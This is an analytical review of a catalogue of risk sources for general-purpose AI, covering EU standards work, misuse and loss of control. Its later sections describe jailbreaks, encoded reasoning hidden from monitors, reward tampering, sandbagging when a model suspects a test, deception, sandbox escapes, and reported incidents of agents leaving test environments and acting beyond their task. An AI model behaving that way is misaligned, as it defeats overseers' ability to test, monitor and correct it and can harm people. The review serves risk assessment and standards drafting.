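# Risk sources for general-purpose AI: the catalogue by Rokas Gipiškis and co-authors

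## What the catalogue is for and what it counts as a risk source

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models are AI models that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A GPAI system is a product or service that contains at least one such model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, by Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, catalogues what can go wrong with these models and systems and what people can do about it. Its entries range from collecting training data to effects on society. Most entries have a title and one or two paragraphs describing either a risk source or a measure against risk. The first version appeared on 30 October 2024 and the second on 15 November.

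Joint first authors Rokas Gipiškis and Ayrton San Joaquin wrote the paper with Ze Shen Chin, Adrian Regenfuß, Ariel Gil and Koen Holtman at the AI Standards Lab, a group that prepares text for AI safety standards. They wrote it for others to copy, especially people drafting technical standards and codes of practice under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI.

Standards carry unusual weight under that law. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) write in *Standard Setting*, a guide that Holtman helped update in 2025, that legislators set the safety outcomes and technical experts work out the methods. Once the European Commission has cited a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that courts and market authorities presume it complies with the matching part of the law. The standards bodies don't pay the experts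 who draft these documents, and by 2025 the experts were well behind schedule, so ready-made paragraphs would clearly help them.

### From source to harm

The catalogue takes most of its definitions from existing documents. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm, as do the AI Act and ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards. It defines a risk source as an element which, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk, which is the wording of ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management. Its definition of harm is broader than the one in Guide 51, which covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. The catalogue adds loss and "negative social development", so a slow decline in public trust can count as well as an accident. A risk management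 measure is anything that lowers risk when applied in its proper context, and methods of finding risk sources also count.

The entry on benign fine-tuning shows how the terms relate. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its own customer letters. The letters are harmless, but training on them can still weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A fraudster then gets the bank's assistant to write a persuasive letter to pensioners, a request the original model would have refused, and some of the pensioners lose their savings. The lost savings are the harm, the weakened refusals are the risk source, and the risk is the likelihood of such losses taken together with their size. The losses also depended on the fraudster and on the bank's failure to test the model again, and the words "in combination"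 cover cases like this.

GPAI models have no single use, so it makes sense to list their sources of risk and not only their harms. An assessor of a lift or an insulin pump can start from what the device is for and ask how that use might injure someone. Customers can reconfigure a GPAI model in ways its developer never planned, but an assessor can still inspect its training data, tests and release.

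Safety work can itself create a risk source. One of the catalogue's examples is the robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model). It guarantees that the model gives the same answer for an input x and any altered input x + δ, as long as the alteration is no larger than a fixed radius r (‖δ‖ ≤ r). An attacker who learns r knows where the guarantee ends and can search for a successful attack just beyond it. Safety training can also go too far, so that a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

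Testing is a less obvious risk source. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability doesn't make the model more dangerous, but the developer may then release it believing it is safe. The authors consider such false negatives among the greatest challenges in risk assessment. They also found that measures against the risk sources in evaluation are generally lacking, which is a problem because developers discover most other risk sources through evaluation.

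Including failed safeguards seems right, because a list that assumed every safeguard worked would mislead the people relying on it. But it requires a definition so broad that it excludes little. Almost any decision leading up to a harm could give rise to risk in combination with something else, so the contents of the list depend on what the authors chose to include.

### What the authors let in

Gipiškis and co-authors state several criteria for the catalogue. Each entry describes a measure without telling anyone to adopt it, and is self-contained so that a drafter can use it alone. The catalogue is neutral between regulatory frameworks and contains no copyrighted third-party text. They did not rank the entries, and they do not present the list as exhaustive.

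The text mostly keeps to this, saying that developers "can" restrict a model's web access during training and that providers "can" clean their data. There are slips. For example, the entry on energy-efficient models says that "consideration should be given" to energy use in both training and deployment. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a drafter would have to notice the word and decide whether to keep it. "May" needs the same care, because standards writers reserve it for permission, while the catalogue often uses it for possibility. prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management that iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces in part, changes "may" to "can" even in the definition of an AI system it borrows from the AI Act. The catalogue's paragraphs therefore need a little editing before they can go into a standard.

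The authors also regard knowledge of the listed risk sources as part of the state of the art, but they label some of the measures experimental, including training methods that make a model difficult to adapt for malicious purposes and techniques for removing particular knowledge from a model after training. This distinction is sensible because people often understand a problem well before anyone has a dependable remedy. The claim about risk sources matters legally because Article 8 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If a regulator accepted the authors' view, a company would struggle to argue that it did not know about a source on the list.

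Gipiškis and co-authors do not state which databases they searched, which terms they used, or how much evidence they required before including a risk source, so the support for individual entries is uneven. They cite four works for the leakage of benchmark questions into training data but none for the limited coverage of capability evaluations, a problem many developers would recognise. Several other entries rest on a single paper. This matters to a regulator deciding whether to accept the catalogue, because prEN 18228 defines the state of the art as what practitioners currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Some of the listed sources would easily meet that test, while others are supported only by the authors' own assertion. A danger missing from the catalogue is not necessarily small or unknown.

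The claim of neutrality also needs qualifying, because the catalogue uses the vocabulary of the AI Act. European law defines "general-purpose AI", "provider", "deployer" and "systemic risk" (in the Act, a risk from highly capable general-purpose AI models that can spread widely through society). Using these terms is natural in a text meant for European drafters, who would otherwise have had to translate it into the Act's language. Still, no entry depends on a particular legal duty, and a reader in Japan or Canada could use the descriptions as they stand.

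### A checklist for one step of an assessment

Figure 1 of the paper shows where the list fits in a safety engineering process. People identify risk sources, apply measures to reduce the risks that follow from them, and repeat these steps until the remaining risk is acceptable. The authors expect the list to serve as a checklist in step B, identifying risk sources.

The draft European standard, prEN 18228, sets out a similar process in more detail. The provider of an AI system first describes its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider then identifies hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the provider adds controls, checks that they work, and evaluates the remaining risk. Monitoring continues once the system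 is on the market, and the provider may have to repeat the process if new information emerges.

A checklist is most useful early in such a sequence because later steps cannot correct an omission. If a team has not thought of a cause of harm, it will not estimate that harm's probability or consider it when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A list compiled by outsiders is particularly helpful for things a development team overlooks because they are somebody else's job, such as missing documentation when organisations share data or a customer's later fine-tuning.

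The catalogue offers less help with the steps after identification. Its measures give ideas for controls, but it includes no probabilities or severity scale for its entries and sets no level at which a risk becomes acceptable. Providers who use it to identify risks still have to assess those risks themselves.

### Free to copy

The authors released the catalogue under a public domain licence, so anyone may reproduce, alter or sell the text without asking permission. The licence applies to the catalogue itself, which is Sections 4 to 10 of the paper and contains the risk sources and measures. It does not cover the discussion or the appendices, including the classification scheme in Appendix D.

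The catalogue's licence makes it easy to reuse in standards. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the AI Act's standards, reserve all rights to exploit their documents for their national members, who sell them. For example, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of draft prEN 18228, costs from €173.40. A drafting committee would need permission to copy a page from an ordinary research paper into such a document, but it can copy from the catalogue without asking. It also doesn't have to name the source, which makes reuse hard to trace.

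### What became of the plan

The standards in the paper's title do not yet exist. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes AI used as a safety component in certain products. It has made no such request for GPAI models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test its code of practice for GPAI models first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats such codes as practical tools similar to standards, but they do not bring the presumption of conformity.

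Even the standards that the Commission did request are late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The rules now take effect in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028. So far one standard has completed the process. EN 18286, on quality management, failed its first vote among the national bodies in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). On 19 October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited it, Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

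The draft standard prEN 18228 is the closest in subject to the catalogue. It went out to the national bodies for voting and comment in May 2026, the German consultation closed on 11 November, and publication is planned for 30 March 2027. The text may change little before then, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard that passes this vote can skip the final one, and that comments will be held for the next version.

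The draft's scope differs from the catalogue's, which would make it hard to copy entries directly. The draft covers AI systems with an intended purpose, and only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts as harm only if it can lead to injury or interfere with someone's rights, so the catalogue's entries on energy consumption and financial instability would qualify only if they were shown to have such effects. The draft also uses the narrower term "hazard", meaning a potential source of harm, where the catalogue uses "risk source". A faulty test fits the term "risk source" more easily than "hazard", because it harms nobody until it lets a dangerous system through.

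The draft does have an annex of about five pages with examples of hazards and the harms they can lead to. The original project proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, was more ambitious. The standard was to include "check lists for AI risk management" with a non-exhaustive overview of the state of the art. The catalogue nearly fits that description, and Pouget and colleagues also suggest that a standard could contain checklists of risks and hazards. By July 2026, the checklist had been separated from the standard, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists it as a technical report still in development. Technical reports provide information but impose no requirements. If the catalogue's wording appears anywhere in European standards, it will most likely be in that technical report.

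No standard or code of practice is known to cite or reuse the catalogue. The free sample of prEN 18228 does not mention it, but the sample leaves out the bibliography. This is weak evidence that nobody has used the catalogue, because its licence does not require credit and committee rules forbid experts to disclose working drafts. The secrecy has drawn official criticism. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

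## How the risk sources are grouped, from training data to effects on society

The catalogue has seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a model. Most groups contain both risk sources and measures, and Gipiškis and colleagues label each item as one or the other. Version 2 has 109 risk sources and 83 measures.

| Group | Risk sources | Measures | When the sources mostly arise |
|---|---|---|---|
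| Model development | 16 | 11 | Development, including later fine-tuning |
| Model evaluations | 26 | 27 | Development, and again after release |
| Attacks and failure modes | 12 | 0 | Use |
| Agency | 12 | 5 | Training, with effects in use |
| Deployment | 1 | 26 | Release |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 5 | Development and use |
| Impacts | 38 | 9 | Use |
| Total | 109 | 83 | |

The number of entries on a subject depends more on how finely the authors divided it than on how dangerous it is. Leaked test questions get six entries, while the heading on weapons has two. The groups also match the stages of development, deployment and use only loosely. For example, the authors list adversarial examples under training, although attackers use them against finished models.

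### Building a model

The model development group covers data, training and fine-tuning. Developers scrape more text from the web than anyone could check by hand, and some of it is false, toxic or planted by an attacker. Strict filters would discard a lot of good data along with the bad. Other entries describe ordinary mistakes, such as people labelling data in a field they don't understand.

One of the training entries is about calibration. When a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A badly calibrated model can still be accurate overall, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

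Half of the entries in this group concern fine-tuning. In some, an attacker might poison the fine-tuning data or retrain a downloadable model for harmful purposes. The risk from benign fine-tuning, as in the earlier example of the bank, is easier to miss because no one intends harm. The bank's model probably became less likely to refuse because fine-tuning changes the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that refusals depend on. Training on customer letters improves the letters but does nothing to preserve the refusals. A neighbouring entry describes catastrophic forgetting, a similar problem in which a model loses earlier skills or knowledge as it learns new tasks.

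Benign fine-tuning also makes the original developer's safety tests out of date. The obvious remedy is for the bank to run its own tests. The catalogue includes a measure of this kind, but lists it in the deployment group, far from the entry on benign fine-tuning. The measures nearer that entry deal with poisoned data and with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Testing it

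Developers often test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions. A model that has already seen the test material can score well without having the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The catalogue has a general entry on this problem, benchmark leakage, and five on particular kinds of contamination:

- Raw data contamination: the model trained on the benchmark's text, without the answers.
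- Annotation contamination: it saw the answers. If it also saw the text of the test questions, its score is worthless.
- Guideline contamination: it saw the instructions for the people who collected or labelled the data, which may include worked examples.
- Cross-lingual contamination: it trained on a translation of the benchmark.
- Post-deployment contamination: users typed benchmark questions into the finished product, and the developer later trained the model on their conversations.

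These distinctions are useful because no single check catches every kind of contamination. Developers can look for passages that appear in both the training data and the benchmark, or search for a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files to make copies easy to find. A translated benchmark may share almost no wording with the original, so a text comparison could miss it. A check made before release also can't detect questions that users enter afterwards.

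The people or models that grade the answers can be wrong too. AI graders may favour longer answers or their own writing, and human graders may approve code with a security flaw they didn't notice. If developers use the grades for training, the model can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

Three entries concern auditors. An auditor may lack the expertise or staff for the job, may be unable to publish a problem it finds, or may have a conflict of interest. Conflicts of interest are harder to see from outside because they can arise even when the auditor is a separate company. If the developer chooses the auditor, an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. One of the measures addresses this by giving early access to outside auditors whom the developer did not select.

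The evaluations group also includes interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Some methods produce a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model. Certain of these methods highlight the edges of objects whichever model they are applied to, so their heat maps reveal little about the model. Researchers can test for this by randomising the model's parameters, because a heat map that stays the same afterwards doesn't reflect what the model had learned.

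Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This text doesn't always match the final answer. In encoded reasoning, which has its own entry, a model hides intermediate steps in text that appears to say something else. In principle, a choice between "so" and "therefore" could carry information that a human reader would miss. The authors suggest that encoded reasoning could emerge without anyone intending it, because it can improve performance. One countermeasure is to paraphrase the text, which keeps its apparent meaning but removes some of the information hidden in the wording.

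The catalogue lists 27 measures for 26 sources of risk in evaluation, but Gipiškis and colleagues think evaluation is not well covered, and the measures themselves support their view. Five deal with contamination, but many others are simply ways to evaluate a model, such as benchmarking and red teaming (simulated attacks to find weaknesses). None deals with an AI grader's preference for its own output.

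### Failures in use and systems that act

The group for attacks and failure modes includes jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards, but several of its entries don't involve an attacker. Irrelevant information in a question can make a model's answer worse. A change in spacing or capitalisation can also affect performance, so two laboratories may get different results from the same model because they formatted their questions differently. Models that look up documents can use false information from a document instead of correct information from their training.

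This is the only group with no measures of its own, though some relevant ones appear in other groups. For example, adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it) is listed under model development.

The agency group covers systems that pursue an objective by acting on their environment. Its entries include deception and self-proliferation, in which a system copies itself to other computers. It also includes specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, which are easy to confuse. In specification gaming, the system achieves the stated objective in a way its users didn't want, because they specified the task badly. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a different goal that happened to produce the right behaviour during training.

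Gipiškis and co-authors illustrate goal misgeneralisation with a scheduling assistant whose user always met people in restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic. The assistant learned to book restaurants, when it should have learned to book whatever the user preferred. When the user asked for an online meeting during the pandemic, the assistant argued that the restaurant was safe. Tests based on the user's earlier meetings would not have revealed the problem, because both goals led to the same bookings.

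### Release and security

The deployment group has 27 items, but the authors label only one as a risk source: developers cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. It can also stop distributing weights it has released, but it can't delete downloaded or leaked copies or force anyone to install a safer version.

Nearly all the other items in the group are risk management measures. Eleven items concern risk assessment, and many of these are techniques from other industries, such as diagrams that trace the causes of an accident. The rest cover release, monitoring and the labelling of AI output.

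One of the labels is wrong. "Release strategy disagreement between developers" is labelled as a risk management measure, but it describes a source of risk. If several developers have similarly capable models and one releases its model without restrictions, malicious users can switch to that model, which defeats the other developers' precautions. Anyone who extracts only the items labelled "Risk source" will miss this entry. Correcting the label would bring the number of risk sources to two for deployment and 110 for the whole catalogue.

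The cybersecurity group is almost as short, with four sources. One is someone with authorised access leaking the model weights, which becomes more likely as developers give access to more people. Another is unintended outbound communication, where a system that needs the internet to look things up also sends out confidential data or orders goods. The other two are malicious external tools and the escape of a system from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software.

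### Effects on the world

The impacts group contains more than a third of the risk sources. Many involve deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and influence campaigns, but others arise when people use systems as intended. Under infrastructure, for instance, the authors describe a traffic camera that moves slightly in the weather, causing the AI system connected to it to miss violations. The group has one privacy entry, on a model's ability to infer a person's age or political leanings from text that mentions neither, and one environmental entry, on the energy needed to train and run large models.

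The catalogue lists correlated failures under bias, where they are easy to overlook. Many products rely on the same few models and can share their flaws. Suppose three lenders each use AI to screen loan applications, and each wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will reject about one good applicant in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they use the same model and make exactly the same errors, all three will reject one in 20. Each lender would measure the same 5% error rate in both cases, so testing the products separately would not reveal the difference.

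Two other entries describe much the same mechanism. In finance, trading systems built on similar models may react to the same signal at the same time and deepen a market fall. In infrastructure, a weakness in one model can cause failures wherever operators have installed that model. The authors put these entries under separate headings and don't link them, so an assessor could easily treat them as unrelated.

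The group has nine measures, which is few for its size. They cover infrastructure, bias, privacy and the environment. The headings on societal effects, finance, cyberattacks and weapons contain 23 risk sources and no measures.

### Causes, harms and duplicates

A risk source, as the catalogue defines it, comes before the harm, but some of the impacts read like harms. The clearest example is "Diminishing societal trust due to disinformation or manipulation". A loss of public trust is itself a harm in the catalogue's sense, and the title also includes its causes. "Damage to critical infrastructure" is a harm too, although the text beneath that title describes a source, the use of AI in power and transport systems.

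Counting some harms as risk sources is partly defensible, because one harm can cause another. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025), who also co-wrote the catalogue, gives the example of AI causing mass unemployment, which then leads to political instability. The entry on trust can be read the same way, because it describes how distrust may spread to other media and leave the public less informed. But on this reading almost any harm could count as a risk source, and the distinction between harms and risk sources would be of little use.

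Gipiškis and colleagues make a similar criticism of the AI Risk Repository, a database maintained at MIT. They point out that some of its subject categories, such as AI system failures, are really causes. They also say their own risk sources are analogous to the "risks" in that database and others, which may explain why the catalogue has the same problem.

Some entries in the catalogue overlap. Separate entries cover disinformation at scale, personalised disinformation, political influence campaigns and the resulting loss of trust. If someone used a chatbot to send thousands of voters false stories tailored to their fears, all four entries could apply, because they describe the campaign's scale, targeting, purpose and result. An assessor who scored each entry separately and added up the scores would count the same danger several times.

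Other lists have similar difficulties. The MIT AI Risk Repository's maintainers assign a risk that fits several subjects to the most appropriate one (*Repository Updates*, 2024), but this doesn't remove duplicates. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI risk repository* that the database contained 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026. They also note that people often use different words for identical concerns. The number of distinct risks is presumably much smaller.

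### A search aid used as a checklist

Gipiškis and co-authors intend the headings as a search aid, not a taxonomy, and acknowledge that some items belong in more than one group. They see no obvious best way to organise such a list, and they consider its completeness more important than its organisation.

Other classifications group risks differently. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) uses four categories based on where a risk originates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses three (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) and states that they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Each scheme suits some purposes better than others, and it would be unreasonable to expect every entry in the catalogue to fit neatly under one heading.

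This is a good answer to complaints about misplaced entries if the assessor reads the whole list. Someone who reads all 109 sources will find correlated failures whether they are under bias or finance. But a search aid should also work for people who look up only the part they need. The authors describe the deployment group as most relevant to organisations that deploy AI systems, and many of these organisations use a model made by someone else. A hospital setting up a chatbot might reasonably start there, but it would find only one labelled source, about open weights. The entries on fine-tuning, irrelevant information, outbound communication and patients' overreliance on the system are all in other groups.

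The reply also doesn't address the mixing of sources and harms, which is a problem with the entries themselves and would remain under any headings. An assessor can check whether a model's weights are public or whether a customer has fine-tuned it, but can't establish by inspecting the model whether it will reduce trust in public institutions. The assessor first has to work out what might cause that loss of trust, such as the model's ability to produce convincing false news reports, and then test for that cause.

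## How the catalogue covers misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The catalogue has no separate group for either. Entries relevant to misuse appear in all seven groups, while most entries on loss of control are in the agency group. An assessor interested in either therefore has to collect the relevant entries.

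### From getting hold of a model to misusing it

A malicious user first needs a capable model. Many companies let anyone open an account, but they can watch for abuse and close accounts. They can't stop misuse this way once the model's weights are public, whether the company released them or someone leaked them. Gipiškis and colleagues add that leaked weights help attackers extract confidential training data, draw out dangerous abilities and find inputs that fool the model.

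The catalogue also covers ways around a model's safeguards. A user who has the weights can fine-tune the model for harmful purposes with a fraction of the time and money that the original training took, while a user without them needs a jailbreak. One of several entries on jailbreaks concerns attacks that someone develops on an open-weight model and then uses successfully against a closed one, so the safety of a company's closed model can depend partly on what its competitors release.

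Jailbreaking has become harder since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models by trying to get around their safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (one that works generally against a model's rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user but probably not a well-funded group.

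The other entries describe what people might do with the model. Some involve dual-use technology, which Gipiškis and co-authors define loosely as technology that can benefit or harm society. They argue that general-purpose models, especially open-weight ones, make such technology accessible to people with little money or expertise.

Three of the four entries under cyberattacks concern misuse. One covers automated searches for software flaws, and another covers help with every stage of an attack, so the two overlap a good deal. The third covers spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message tailored to one person, usually to obtain passwords or other sensitive data. The fourth entry covers models that write insecure code for honest programmers.

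The entries on influence campaigns and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) mostly concern deception, although deepfakes can also be used for harassment and extortion. The catalogue rightly notes that even an excellent tool for detecting AI-generated material doesn't help people who have never heard of it or can't access it.

Unlike some other misuse, surveillance may not require a jailbreak, because the misuser may be a customer, such as a government that buys a system to monitor its critics. The catalogue describes this danger in two sentences and offers no measure aimed at it.

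### Weapons in 2024 and 2026

The main weapons entry covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and AI that makes existing weapons more autonomous. A second entry covers the misuse of drug-discovery models to develop toxins. In the main entry, Gipiškis and co-authors state that current systems "do not significantly aid a malicious actor" in creating weapons, although they see early signs of such help.

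That was a reasonable judgement in October 2024, but a drafter shouldn't copy it into a standard now. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for known types of weapons rather than novel ones. Models also have much more knowledge than they did then. AISI found that their knowledge of chemistry and biology is well beyond PhD level, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

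But knowledge doesn't necessarily translate into laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This trial is the best evidence against alarm, but it has limits. The models were more than a year old by the time of Anthropic's system card, and a trained biologist might get more out of a model than a novice would. A trial of this size could also miss a small effect. Anthropic's decision was a judgement about a newer model, not a measurement of what attackers can do with it. The two findings are compatible, and an up-to-date entry would record that at least one leading developer now treats help with known weapons as a real possibility, and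 that a trial of older models found no clear benefit to novices.

The cyberattack entries are less dated because they describe what models "can" or "may" do. By 2026, AI agents had hacked real systems, sometimes during tests and without a malicious user.

### Systems that pursue the wrong goal

The agency group begins with systems that do something other than what people wanted. Suppose a developer rewards a coding assistant whenever its program passes a set of tests. Writing a program that passes those tests but fails on everything else would be specification gaming, and altering the software that calculates the score would be reward tampering. The catalogue also covers measurement tampering, where a system interferes with the sensors or data used to calculate the score. For example, a cleaning robot might block its own camera so that no dirt shows up.

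According to a separate entry, a model that has learned a mild form of specification gaming, such as telling users what they want to hear, may go on to tamper with its reward without further training. If so, assessors should take flattery seriously even when it does little harm itself.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains capable in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Gipiškis and co-authors distinguish this from an ordinary failure in such conditions, where a system performs badly. In one example, a scheduling assistant kept booking restaurants after its user asked to meet online. It was still good at scheduling and persuasion, but it used those skills to argue with its user. A user might find it harder to win such an argument with a more capable system.

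### Deception without intent

Four entries deal with deception, which the catalogue defines as behaviour that reliably misleads people or other AI systems. A developer may have trained the system to deceive, or deception may be a good strategy for reaching the system's goal, as bluffing is in poker. According to the catalogue, even very simple learning systems have used such strategies. Another entry concerns misleading statements that lead to unauthorised actions. For example, a system might tell a user that it isn't collecting data while it stores the conversation.

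The remaining entry is for systems that mislead people because their own model of the world is wrong. The catalogue counts this as deception, though most people would call it a mistake, because it defines deception by its effect and not by intention. This definition is practical because an assessor can check whether users end up with false beliefs without establishing what the system was trying to do. But the remedy depends on the cause. Better training data may correct a mistake, but it would do little about a system that has learned that misleading people works.

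### Models that suspect a test

Situational awareness is a system's ability to understand its circumstances and act on that understanding. A robot vacuum cleaner has a simple form of it when it maps a room. A more sophisticated system might detect whether it is in training, under evaluation or in ordinary use.

Such a system could deliberately underperform when developers test it for dangerous capabilities, so that they judge it safe to release. Gipiškis and his co-authors compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected laboratory tests and cut emissions while they ran. They add that the developer or an attacker could also cause the underperformance, which would then be a form of misuse.

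In research behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model underperformed, or even that it can tell tests from ordinary use. The latter depends on how often it suspects a test when there isn't one. If that figure is also close to 96%, its suspicion is almost no guide to whether it is being tested. If the figure is much lower, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

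The catalogue lists only one measure under this heading, a benchmark for situational awareness. A benchmark can show that a model has this ability, but evaluators would still need a way to get trustworthy results from the model.

### Leaving the test environment

In the catalogue, a system counts as self-proliferating even if it copies itself only within the same data centre. The catalogue proposes testing systems for this ability in a secure environment. Developers rely on sandboxes when they test for dangerous abilities, so the entry on systems bypassing a sandbox is especially important. Yet in describing sandboxing as a measure, the authors write that harmful outputs "will be contained", which is too confident given their entry on escapes.

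In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The 2024 entry rightly included this possibility.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts a related incident, in which agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task. AISI had given the agents internet access, so the case fits the catalogue's entry on unintended outbound communication better than the one on sandboxes. This affects the remedy, because an operator whose system misuses access it was given should reduce that access rather than strengthen the sandbox. The catalogue includes a measure for this called least privilege, which limits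 a system to the permissions its task requires. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time. By October it could resume most of its work.

Containment isn't enough if nobody notices when it fails. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies reacted quickly to the summer's incidents, but that methods for detecting loss of control have fallen behind AI's capabilities. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI found many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected. The catalogue covers part of this problem in its entries on encoded reasoning and on written reasoning that doesn't match a model's final answer.

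### What has no entry

The catalogue has no separate entries for resisting shutdown, seeking power or the gradual loss of human influence. A few entries cover related risks. Self-proliferation can include acquiring money to pay for computing, which is a kind of power-seeking, but the catalogue mentions it only as a way for a model to copy itself. The entry on open weights describes a model that its developer can't withdraw because other people have copies, not because the model resists. The entry on overreliance concerns individual users who trust a system too much, and doesn't cover institutions that hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back.

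The missing entry on shutdown seems the most serious of the three. Under one of the catalogue's own measures, it may be advisable to recall a deployed system after catching it in adversarial behaviour, which only works if people can still switch the system off.

### Six levels of autonomy

Gipiškis and co-authors distinguish autonomy from agency in Appendix C, which covers autonomous systems. An agentic system is autonomous only if it can act without needing human supervision. A trading program that waits for a person to approve every trade is agentic but has little autonomy.

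Adapting an earlier scheme, the authors assess systems on five properties:

- Transparency: a supervisor can observe how the system gets from its inputs to its outputs.
- Determinacy: the same input always produces the same output.
- Adaptability: the system can learn while it operates.
- Cooperation: the system can change how it interacts with its environment with the help of people or other AI systems.
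- Self-modification and replication: the system can change its own components or copy itself without human help.

These properties define six levels. The name of the highest, "autopoietic", means self-producing.

| Level | Transparent | Deterministic | Adaptable | Cooperative | Self-modifying or self-replicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2. Non-transparent | No | Yes | No | No | No |
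| 3. Indeterministic | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Adaptable | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Cooperative | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. Autopoietic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions of the levels contradict Gipiškis and co-authors' claim that systems at higher levels pose all the risks of those at lower levels, and more. At level 2, a supervisor can't see how the system reaches its outputs, which is itself a risk source. Systems at levels 3 to 6 are transparent by definition, so they don't have that problem.

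The most likely explanation is a mistake in the definitions. Every other step up the scale changes one property, but the step from level 2 to level 3 changes two, because systems become transparent again and stop being deterministic. If levels 3 to 6 were non-transparent, this step would change only one, and the claim would be much more plausible. The correction would also make room for today's language models, which fit no level as written because they are hard to see into and usually give varying answers to the same question.

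The catalogue's examples associate specification gaming with adaptable systems and sandbox escapes with autopoietic ones. But a system can exploit a badly written task without learning during operation, and it can leave a sandbox without copying or modifying itself. An assessor who took the levels literally might not check for sandbox escapes until level 6, which would be much too late.

### Advice outside the catalogue

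Appendix C also contains the paper's firmest advice. The authors recommend that providers and users not build autonomous systems with GPAI models unless they can verify that adequate supervision and controls are in place. They also think providers should advise customers against building highly autonomous systems, or even forbid it.

The tone here differs sharply from the catalogue's neutral descriptions. This doesn't break the authors' own rule, because the appendix isn't part of the catalogue. But a committee that copied only the catalogue would leave out their strongest warning, including their view that measures for autonomous GPAI systems are lacking.

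Companies have largely done the opposite. UK AISI says AI systems are increasingly deployed as agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy. A general ban on building such systems would probably be rejected now, so the condition about adequate supervision has become the more useful part of the advice. AISI's findings on monitoring suggest that this condition is getting harder to meet.

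### The four risks in the EU Code of Practice

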